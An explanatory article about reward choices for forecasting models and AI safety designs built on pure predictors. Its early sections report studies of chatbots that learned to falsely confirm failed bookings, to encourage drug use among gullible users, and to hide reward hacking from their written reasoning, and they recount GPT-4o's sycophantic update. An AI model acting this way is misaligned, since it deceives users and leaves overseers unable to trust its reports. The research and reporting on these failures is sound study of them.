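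In one task, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another task, users talked about harmful desires, such as using drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Despite its initial safety training, the chatbot learned to do this within a few rounds.

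Most real users probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to use drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only 2 percent of the simulated users susceptible and described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use among those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It could still identify the susceptible users when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

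The reward favored this selective behavior, because encouragement earned good ratings only from susceptible users. The behavior is strong evidence that training can reward a model for adapting its reports to a user's weaknesses. It is weaker evidence that the model searches for ways to get good ratings, because a learned rule that links certain descriptions to encouragement would give the same results.

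When Williams and colleagues asked the trained model to reason before answering, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and some passages openly considered manipulating the user for the user's own benefit. But as they acknowledge, written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation behind an answer, so this evidence doesn't settle the matter either. They also tried rewarding results over as many as ten steps, where planning would be more useful, but training became unstable and the harmful behavior didn't increase much.

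Their attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data, but it improved scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

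### The GPT-4o withdrawal

The problem affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

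In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Developers face the same risk when they mix an accuracy score with a decision loss.

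Before the release, automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model had liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The user trial couldn't be an independent check, because it measured much the same reaction that training had rewarded.

The episode shows that such a model can pass a large developer's release process, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The company also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

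### Rating advice after seeing the result

If raters reward false promises because they can't yet see the results, developers can ask for the rating later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which sets have it. In ordinary RLHF, the rater judges the advice at the end of the conversation. In RLHS, a simulated shopper first decides what to buy, another model simulates the outcome, and the rater then judges the advice.

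The raters in training were language models, but Liang and colleagues tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the advice before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product. "True utility" is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For buying a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

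| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally at first, but the one trained on immediate ratings left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, it falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did.

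Rewarding the outcome of a decision therefore made the reports more truthful. The theory of decision losses predicts this for sensible shoppers, because a television's resolution is an exogenous outcome. The simulated outcome removes the incentive for false promises even if it is inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's answer can't influence it. The same principle applies when an adviser is scored on tests that the advice can't affect.

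The benefits partly carried over to other tasks. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 0.700, and training on later ratings lowered it to 0.667. These differences are small compared with those in the shopping study.

Delayed ratings also couldn't reflect whether a chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase, because participants who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products. The method is harder to apply when consequences take years to appear or have many causes, as with career advice.

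### Pressure on a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for problems. If training penalizes certain content in the reasoning, the model may learn to leave that content out. Google found evidence of this in a small training run that directly trained a model's written reasoning. Google measured how often the model mentioned shortcuts, or reward hacking, and how often it took them.

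Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A reader who saw only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent along with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

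In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop. But the result comes from a single small run that was not part of training any production model.

Written reasoning can also become misleading without direct pressure of this kind. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat while writing as if they were solving the problem. This happened when training penalized moving away from the original model's behavior, plausibly because the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so the penalty discouraged models from discussing it openly.

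The incentive in these runs is similar to the one in approval training, although no human reactions were involved. The reward depends on how a report looks to a reader or a grading program, not on whether it is true.

### Applying this to numerical forecasters

A frost predictor can influence people only by raising or lowering a number, while a language model has far more ways to do so, such as inventing statistics or changing the subject. Language models also receive information about the user. A predictor whose only input is weather data might learn to exaggerate to everyone, but it can't single out the most gullible 2 percent of farmers. It could if its inputs included each farmer's past decisions.

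The kind of reward matters more. Chatbot training often rewards answers that people rate highly, and an answer's wording can always influence its rating. Ordinary decision-focused learning rewards low costs, calculated from recorded outcomes that no forecast can change. Its reward is therefore closer to the shoppers' later ratings than to their first impressions.

Suppose the farmer rates forecasts in the evening and gives higher ratings to those that don't call for protecting the crop. Training on those ratings favors reporting a frost probability of 0.2 or less every night. On a night with a 0.3 chance of frost, the farmer then leaves the crop unprotected and loses 3 on average, instead of paying 2 for protection.

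The chatbot experiments are therefore weak evidence that training on recorded costs produces false forecasts, but much stronger evidence about forecasters rewarded for customer satisfaction or subscription renewals. An electricity company that trained its demand forecaster on its planners' satisfaction would take a similar risk to OpenAI's, even if the forecaster output only numbers. If the company trained it on fuel bills instead, forecasts that pleased the planners would be rewarded only if they also reduced the bills.

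## Why developers add usefulness rewards to forecasters

An electricity company can train its forecasting model by rewarding accuracy, lower fuel bills or its planners' satisfaction. Developers of language models that forecast world events have a similar choice, and those who publish their methods mostly reward accuracy. The pressure to reward something else comes largely from customers, who buy forecasts to make money or plan better.

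### Training on questions with known answers

The training program picks a question about an event that is already over, such as whether a candidate won an election, so no forecast can affect the outcome. It gives the model only news from before a cutoff date, and the model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. The program collects several answers to the same question, scores each against what happened, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more likely.

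In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The main reward was the negative Brier score. A larger run added 100,000 automatically generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, seven combined forecasts from the resulting model had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's own prices. In the larger run, the reward also penalized gibberish and could include a bonus for a good explanation, so it didn't reward only accuracy.

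All strictly proper scores have the same best report, but they can still produce different forecasters. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of the model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions, using a different score for each copy. Three of the five scores have the form

$$-\,y\int_q^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt \;-\; (1-y)\int_0^q t\,w(t)\,dt,$$

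where $q$ is the report, $y$ is the outcome and $w(t)$ is a weight. Just as the average frost bill of a region of farmers amounts to a Brier score, each of these scores amounts to the bill of a crowd of users, and $w(t)$ sets how much the users with an action threshold of $t$ count. Equal weights give the Brier score, apart from a constant factor. The score called Beta(2,8) favors low thresholds, with an average of 0.2, and Beta(8,8) concentrates on thresholds near 0.5.

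| Training score | Brier score | Calibration error | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

Beta(8,8) improved calibration the least, plausibly because fewer than 30 percent of the events happened, so most good forecasts were well below the thresholds it emphasizes. The main comparison used one training run per score, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, developers who pick a proper score are also picking which users' decisions count most, even if they don't realize it.

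Those models were given their evidence, but *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find it too. The model searches an archive of dated news articles, reads some of them, runs calculations and reports probabilities, repeating this on several dates before the event. The reward for each report is its negative Brier score, minus a small penalty if the format is wrong. Training on 1,028 Polymarket events reduced the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of later questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores add up the errors on all possible answers to a question, and there are often more than two. Ye and colleagues also had the original and trained models forecast from each other's evidence, and found that training had made the model better both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities.

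### How rescaling can spoil a proper score

A strictly proper reward doesn't guarantee that training favors honest reports, because the training program may transform the reward before using it. GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning method, subtracts the average score of a group of answers from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division, unlike the subtraction, can make training favor misreports.

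Suppose an event has a 20 percent chance of happening and the model's reports cluster closely around 0.2. If the event happens, the Brier penalty is $(1-q)^2$, which changes at a rate of 1.6 as the report changes. If it doesn't, the penalty is $q^2$, which changes at a rate of only 0.4. The scores in a group therefore vary four times as much when the event happens. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, so the rare, large penalties lose most of their influence. By a formula that Ye and colleagues derive for large groups, training then pushes the reports towards

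$$\frac{0.2/1.6}{0.2/1.6+0.8/0.4}\approx 0.06$$

instead of 0.2. As the reports fall, the imbalance grows and the target falls further, so the model drifts towards reporting no chance at all.

In Turtel and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a model trained with standard GRPO put 39 percent of its forecasts below 10 percent or above 90 percent, including many at exactly 0 or 1. The figure was 8 percent when training omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. A developer using standard GRPO could therefore sincerely describe the training as accuracy-only while rewarding overconfidence.

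### Grading the research instead of the result

Questions about the future can take months to settle, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was reasonable. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) checked 150 research runs by leading models on 30 live questions. Runs with errors in the research or reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them.

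They therefore trained a 35-billion-parameter model on grades from a second language model, which is never shown the outcome. This judge grades each stage of the research on the choice of searches, the handling of sources, the reasoning, the basis for the probabilities and the quality of the forecaster's notes. Fabricated facts and other serious violations result in a score of −1, however good the rest is.

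| Version of the model | Brier score, ForecastBench (229 questions) | Brier score, Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| With a note-keeping tool, no training | – | 0.193 |
| After imitating example research runs | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After training on grades, first method (PPO) | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| After training on grades, second method (GRPO) | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Human forecasters | – | 0.134 |

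Rewarding good research thus improved accuracy, although on the Polymarket questions most of the gain came before the graded training.

The grades also depend on how defensible a forecast looks to the judge, not just on its accuracy. Suppose the evidence supports 0.3, and two answers argue equally well for 0.3 and 0.45. The judge may give both the same grade, although the first would get a better Brier score on average. If the judge found confident arguments more impressive, training would favor confidence. Approval training creates the same incentive when raters can't check an answer. Chai and colleagues prove that training on grades is equivalent on average to training on outcomes, with less noise, but only if the grades correctly predict the final reward. A persuasive but wrong argument can violate that condition. The improved Brier scores suggest that this wasn't a major problem in their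 experiments, but longer or more intense training could make it one.

### What customers want from a forecast

A better accuracy score doesn't always mean better decisions. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compares the European weather center's conventional model with a machine-learning model, ArchesWeatherGen, on the weather of 2021. The two models had similar standard accuracy scores for temperatures 15 days ahead. The paper then simulates growers who use the forecasts to decide whether to protect their plants from frost. Compared with the conventional model's forecasts, the machine-learning model's led to costs up to 15 percent lower for hardy plants but up to 11 percent higher for plants damaged by milder cold.

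Raeth and Ludwig made up the growers' costs because they found no real ones in usable form. They also checked each model against a different record of observed weather, which may explain some of the difference. They trained no models in this study but suggested training weather models on users' costs as future work, which they did in a separate 2026 paper, *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*. But growers could also benefit from choosing whichever existing model suits their plants, with no change to how the models are trained.

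Research on bike-sharing reports larger gains. *End-to-End Decision-Focused Prediction in Dynamic Bike-Sharing Rebalancing* (Fu, Wan and Luo, 2026) used past trips in Boston to simulate a morning in which 20 workers move bikes between 95 stations. It counted the customers who found no bike to rent or no space to return one. At peak times, a decision-trained system had at least 34 percent fewer such customers than systems that were trained to forecast demand accurately and then planned the moves. The abstract gives a gain of up to 56 percent over these systems, but the results section gives that figure for the comparison with moving no bikes at all. The gains come from academic simulations, not from an operator's reported savings. The competing systems also used a different planning method, so the training objective may not account for the whole difference.

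The bike system's main demand forecaster stays fixed, and decision training adjusts only a small layer that scales and shifts the forecasts before they reach the planner. An operator could therefore keep the original forecasts for other purposes, such as deciding how many bikes to buy.

Among customers, investors have the most obvious reason to care about results. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems, notes that systems in finance are judged by their returns as well as their forecast scores. It adds that the M6 forecasting competition highlighted the difference between predictive skill and profitable decisions. Companies also sell AI for planning. Tech.eu's *Principle wants companies to stop predicting the future — and start simulating it* (2026) describes a product that simulates hundreds of possible outcomes,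 from competitors' moves to geopolitical shocks. A customer who buys simulations to choose a strategy will probably judge them by whether the strategy works.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued more generally in 2016 that AI tools that only provide information tend to become agents, because agents perform better. An agent that acts on its own conclusions saves its owner the time needed to read a report and decide. An agent that chooses what data to collect and what to calculate can also learn and predict better than a system that passively receives data.

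Ye and colleagues' results support the second part of this argument, since their model improved partly by learning to search. But the reward was still accuracy, and searching an archive of old articles can't change the events being forecast. A forecaster can therefore become more of an agent in how it gathers evidence without being rewarded for steering outcomes. This is harder to guarantee if its research can affect the world, for example by emailing people involved in the event. Xu and colleagues likewise treat agency as a matter of degree, and caution that more agency isn't by itself evidence of more accurate forecasts.

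### Trading profit as a reward

Trading profit seems to reward accuracy and usefulness together, because a trader profits by being right where the market is wrong. But the link is looser than it looks. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example with three possible outcomes, each with a contract that pays 1 if that outcome occurs:

| Outcome | Forecast | Market price | True probability |
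|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

The forecast has a better expected Brier score than the market prices. But if the forecaster bets on the first outcome, where its forecast exceeds the market price by the most, it pays 0.10 for a contract worth 0.05.

Whether profit rewards honest forecasts depends on how the trading program turns a forecast into a bet. Suppose a contract costs 0.50 and the event has a 60 percent chance of happening. One program buys a single contract if the forecast is above the price and bets against the event if it is below. Another bets in proportion to the disagreement, buying four contracts for each full point between forecast and price, so a forecast of 0.6 leads it to buy 0.4 contracts. These are the expected profits, ignoring fees:

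| Forecast | Single contract | Proportional bet, fixed price | Proportional bet, price moves to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.16 |

With single contracts, no forecast earns more profit than the honest one, but any forecast above 0.50 earns just as much. The sensible farmer's bill follows the same pattern.

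When the program places proportional bets at a fixed price, training the forecaster on profit encourages it to exaggerate. A trader who believed the forecast and cared only about average profit would buy as many contracts as possible. The program bets more cautiously, so an inflated forecast raises its expected profit, much as an inflated frost forecast helps the distrustful farmer. This caution may be sensible because large bets can bankrupt a trader, but rewarding only average profit trains the forecaster to counteract it.

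The last column describes an automated market maker, a program that sells contracts at a price that rises with each purchase. A trader with a forecast of 0.9 keeps buying until the price reaches 0.9, and pays an average of 0.70 for contracts worth 0.60. In this market, profit equals the improvement in the Brier score over the original market price, on Brier's original scale, so training on profit is the same as training for accuracy.

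Gu and colleagues prove a general formula for bets of this kind:

$$\text{profit} = \text{accuracy advantage} + \text{distance from the market} - \text{cost of moving the price}.$$

The accuracy advantage is the forecaster's expected score minus the market's, and the distance measures how far the forecast is from the market price. With an automated market maker, the last two terms cancel. But the largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, match buy and sell orders, and a small order there may hardly move the price. In that case, forecasters who are more accurate than the market earn a positive expected profit from proportional bets, and Gu and colleagues prove that proportional betting is essentially the only strategy with that guarantee. A forecaster can also profit without being more accurate than the market.

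In tests on past forecasts by 18 leading models, GPT-5.5 with one prompt would have earned a return of 16.8 percent even though its forecasts were worse than the market's. Its inaccuracy lowered the return by 15.4 percentage points, but its distance from the market raised it by 32.2. A developer who chose models by profit might keep this one despite its worse forecasts. In a live test, a Gemini 3 trading agent turned 200 dollars into 361 in 26 days, a return of 80 percent, or 24 percent without the three best and three worst trades. The test was too short and small to establish that the method reliably makes money.

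A developer who wants to train on trading results can restore the incentive for honesty by rewarding the logarithm of wealth instead of profit. Suppose the trader divides all its money among the outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities, which is a form of the Kelly strategy. Its wealth is then multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{forecast probability of the actual outcome}}{\text{market price of that outcome}}.$$

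The logarithm of this ratio is the forecaster's logarithmic score minus the market's, where higher scores are better. The forecaster can't affect the market's score, so the reward is strictly proper as long as the bets don't move prices. Kelly bets did badly in Gu and colleagues' tests because the models' probabilities were often wrong, but a training reward is supposed to penalize wrong probabilities.

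All of this assumes that trading doesn't change the event. That is always true when replaying old markets, but it may not be true in live trading. A widely followed forecaster could buy contracts on a bank's failure and then publish an alarming forecast. If other traders believed it, the price would rise and the forecaster could sell at a profit, even if the bank survived. If depositors believed it, they might withdraw their money and cause the failure. Profit would then reward the forecaster for influencing people, and the effect would be strongest for forecasters with large positions or large audiences.

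### Judging forecasts by their consequences

When people use a forecast to decide who gets help, accuracy on past records can be a poor goal. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, by Zezulka and Genin, discusses a well-known case of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. Doctors had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so a model accurately predicted that these patients were less likely to die. If doctors had used the forecasts to send low-risk patients home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that kept them alive.

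Requiring forecasts to be accurate after deployment doesn't solve this. A forecaster could report a medium risk for patients with asthma, leading doctors to give them mediocre care with medium results. The forecast would come true, but the patients would be worse off. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should judge such forecasts by the results they cause. This view is appealing because it seems callous to insist on an accurate forecast when a false one would save lives. Zezulka and Genin quote Juan Perdomo's suggestion that predictions might "actively steer" outcomes towards socially desirable targets.

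Zezulka and Genin argue against this with an invented example about job training. Caseworkers in one city reserve training places for people at moderate risk of staying unemployed. To get more women into training, the modelers label more of them as moderate risk. This works until the caseworkers notice that the risk scores have changed. They then reserve places for people with low scores, who are more often men, and the plan backfires.

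Steering also requires someone to settle the goal in advance. Officials may disagree about whether training should go to those who need it most or those who would benefit most. If each side trains a forecaster on its own goal, neither can rely on its forecaster to predict what the other side's policy would achieve, which both need to know to reach a compromise.

Their alternative is to forecast what would happen to each person with and without help. A doctor would then see that a patient with asthma has a high risk at home and a low risk in intensive care, and the officials could use the same pair of forecasts to compare their policies. These forecasts are harder to check because, as with the two repairs, each patient receives only one of the two treatments. Estimating the other outcome from past records again requires assuming that no hidden factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

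The case against steering is strongest when people disagree about goals or reuse the forecasts for other purposes. It is weaker when everyone agrees on the goal and only an automatic procedure serving that goal uses the forecasts, as in the Indian phone-call program. Even there, developers can judge the whole system by its consequences without presenting its internal numbers as genuine probability estimates.

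### Reasons to keep rewarding accuracy

Public contests encourage developers to compete on accuracy. ForecastBench, for example, releases new questions every two weeks and publishes Brier scores for models and people. A model trained to exaggerate would usually score worse there. Contests protect less against exaggeration if a company enters one model and sells another, or adds a decision-trained layer for each customer.

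A company that sells forecasts to many customers also has a reason to train for accuracy. Growers of Raeth and Ludwig's hardy and sensitive plants needed different things from a forecast, so a model trained on one grower's costs could harm another. An accurate probability lets each customer apply their own threshold, so the company doesn't have to learn everyone's costs or retrain the model when they change. These advantages matter less to a company that has one large customer or makes the decisions itself.

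Like the caseworkers, customers who compare forecasts with outcomes may stop trusting a forecaster that exaggerates. Legal liability might also discourage exaggeration, since a company could probably defend an honest estimate more easily than a number designed to influence the customer. However, there is little evidence that liability affects how developers train forecasters.

It is also unclear how common usefulness rewards are in commercial forecasting. Turtel and colleagues (2025) calculated that betting one contract on each test question using their model's forecasts would have earned $52, compared with $39 using o1's, but they did this after training and didn't use profit as a reward. Trading firms and forecasting start-ups have reason to keep their methods secret, so published research may not represent what they do. An outsider would need to know the reward, any rescaling the training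 program applies to it, and how the company chooses which trained model to sell. The choice of model matters because a company that trains ten models purely for accuracy and sells the one that earned its customers the most money is also selecting for usefulness.

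## Safety designs that rely on a pure predictor

A company that sells whichever forecaster earned its customers the most may end up selling biased forecasts. Choosing a predictor by the results of its answers is a more serious problem for some designs for safe AI. These designs depend on a powerful predictor whose developers never reward it for those results, so that people can trust its predictions about what an action would cause or what another AI system is about to do.

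### Oracles and conditioned predictors

The older name for such a system is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its answers can still change events. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the example of a trusted oracle whose forecast of rising share prices makes people buy, which raises prices. They want oracles to be "consequence-blind", meaning that an answer's effects don't influence whether the oracle gives it, but they say nobody knows how to train for this.

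Stuart Armstrong proposed a partial solution in which developers keep randomly chosen answers secret until the questions resolve, and train the oracle only on those answers, which can't have influenced the outcomes. This discards most of the possible training data. Secrecy can also fail, because users who need a hidden answer will probably ask again in different words. If two companies have such oracles, each oracle could also end up predicting the effects of the other company's published forecasts.

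A later proposal, conditioning predictive models, starts from a language model that predicts text. The user describes a situation and asks the model for a document from that situation, such as a safety paper from a world where nobody has built advanced AI. Rubi and Johannes think such a world might produce useful safety research but wouldn't produce good policies for delaying advanced AI. It is also unclear whether a model trained on text from our world would faithfully predict a different world.

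### Scientist AI

LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit behind Scientist AI, has worked out its design in much more detail. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. They want a system with a lot of intelligence but little goal-directedness and few affordances. Its predictor takes a question and context and outputs a probability. Separate program code, called the scaffold, does everything else, such as searching databases or carrying out a plan.

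The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which gives every possible explanation of the world a probability and favors simple ones, and then reweights the explanations by how well they account for the data. For a question $y$ in context $x$, the target is

$$P_n(y\mid x) = P_0(y\mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ is a fixed set of $n$ records. Suppose two equally simple explanations fit the records equally well, and one implies a 4 percent chance of harm while the other implies none. The posterior is 2 percent. Ordinary training might settle on either explanation and report 4 percent or zero.

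Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero for the posterior and positive for every other predictor. This requirement is similar to strict propriety for a scoring rule, but stricter. For example, a network that had memorized last winter's weather could output 0 or 1 for each night and get a perfect Brier score on that record while still being far from the posterior.

### Separating facts from claims

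Most text records what somebody chose to write, which may be false. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that imitating such text, like training for approval, can give a model goals that nobody intended. LawZero's design therefore attaches a source to nearly every statement before training. For example, it is true that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, whether or not the Earth is doing so. Only direct measurements, computer outputs and proven statements enter the data as facts.

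Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat them, whereas Scientist AI should only learn more about the people who make them.

A second network, the Explainer, proposes possible causes for each record so that the predictor estimates what is true. When the record is a claim, these causes must include the claim being true. If fifty laboratories report that a compound dissolves in water, the truth of the claim would explain all fifty reports, while explaining them by unrelated motives would take a separate motive for each. Bengio and colleagues expect such shared explanations to dominate, but they present this as an assumption for others to test. They also specify what the data processing must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

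### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training must not reward, rank or select a predictor for the effects of deploying its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. This rule applies to both the loss and the choice of which saved version of the network to keep. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Later training runs can include events that happened after deployment, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

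Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Let $\sigma$ be any relabeling of future events that changes neither the past nor the prior probabilities. A predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if

$$Q(y\mid x) = Q(\sigma y\mid \sigma x)$$

for every such relabeling. Imagine a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn, with odds that depend partly on the published forecast. To hold the counter at +5, a predictor would have to push it right whenever it was below 5 and left whenever it was above. Swapping left and right changes nothing about the past or the prior, so a consequence-invariant predictor must pull towards −5 as strongly as towards +5, and can't hold the counter at either.

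But a predictor that always pulls the counter back to 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the property is difficult to check from a system's behavior. They require it of the training process and not of every network along the way, since an imperfect network will almost always have some lopsided errors.

### The guardrail

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it asks the predictor how likely a specified harm $H$ is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. It withholds the answer when

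$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha,$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds and $\alpha$ is a limit that people set. An answer that raises the risk from 1 to 1.5 percent adds 0.41 to the log-odds, about as much as one that raises it from 20 to 27 percent. The rule assumes that silence is the cautious option, which would be false if, for example, a doctor needed the answer to treat a patient.

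The same check can apply to an agent's actions. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the weakness, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness, and the surrounding code compares these estimates with safety limits. A guardrail like this is designed to respond to predicted consequences, but people can inspect the limits it uses.

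### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues want to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor at any step, from the random initial network through the many imperfect ones that follow. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, such as an escape from human oversight, by more than a set amount compared with never answering. These log-odds are computed from the honest posterior because nobody knows the true probabilities.

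Sort all predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

In each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most $C$ times the starting share, and therefore at most $CR$. The overall probability is a weighted average over the bands, so it is also at most $CR$. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If $C$ is a billion, the bound is 1 and provides no guarantee.

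Bengio and colleagues illustrate how small $R$ might be with a mental-health chatbot that uses the predictor as its guardrail. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error had a 1 percent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They offer this figure only for a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

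Errors in a neural network are rarely independent, because the same weights produce all its outputs. A single number that scaled down the network's log-odds would shrink every difference that the guardrail checks, and could cause thousands of errors at once. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors might not be rare if their errors hardly affect the training loss. They expect broad errors to raise the loss, so honest training would tend to correct them. The choice of training loss therefore matters more than the number of separate errors.

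The rarity of dangerous networks among random ones would prove little by itself. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, but training finds them because the loss leads to them. The argument for a small $C$ is that nothing in honest training leads to dangerous networks, except accidental correlations between danger and whatever the training program responds to, such as gradient size.

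The whole safety argument rests on these assumptions:

- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss.
- Training doesn't make them much more common at any level.
- No part of training or model selection depends on the effects of deployed answers.
- Nobody has built a harmful aim into the prior or chosen the data to produce one.
- The honest posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment, even though many small, acceptable risks can add up to a large one.

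Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, misleading queries, interactions between several predictors, and agents built on top of the predictor. Nobody can calculate $R$ or $C$ directly. Researchers could refute a claim that $R$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

Even if the assumption about $C$ is false, the predictor approaches the posterior with enough computing power, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe. This result doesn't establish how much computing power is enough.

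### Testing decision-aware training against the requirements

We can test decision-focused learning against two requirements that Bengio and colleagues set, though they don't discuss the method. The no-feedback requirement forbids training on the effects of deployed predictions. The honest-minimum requirement allows only the honest posterior to minimize the training loss. A training method can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

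Training on the sensible farmer's bill, replayed over past winters, meets the no-feedback requirement because no deployed forecast affected those records. It fails the honest-minimum requirement because many false reports cost this farmer no more than the truth.

Consequence invariance forbids rewards for the predicted effects of an answer. A strict reading might rule out even this replay, because a replayed bill is the predicted effect of acting on an answer. That reading is probably too strict, since it would also rule out the Brier score, which amounts to a region's average frost bill.

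Fixed data alone don't make a loss honest. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier trained with double weight on one class has a preference. If developers counted frosty nights twice in the logarithmic score, the best report for a 0.3 chance of frost would be

$$\frac{2\times 0.3}{2\times 0.3 + 0.7} \approx 0.46.$$

Adding a Brier score to the sensible farmer's bill meets the honest-minimum requirement, at least when there is enough data that memorization isn't a problem. But if most of the weight is on the bill, a predictor whose errors don't change the farmer's decisions can have nearly the same loss as an honest one, so a low loss is weaker evidence of honesty than it would be under the Brier score alone. For the distrustful farmer, even a small weight on the bill can make the combined loss fail the requirement.

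| Training | No feedback from deployed predictions? | Is only the honest report best? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible farmer's bill on past records | Yes | No, many reports tie |
| The same bill plus a Brier score | Yes | Yes, but perhaps by very little |
| Distrustful farmer's bill plus a Brier score | Yes | No, above about 4 percent weight on the bill |
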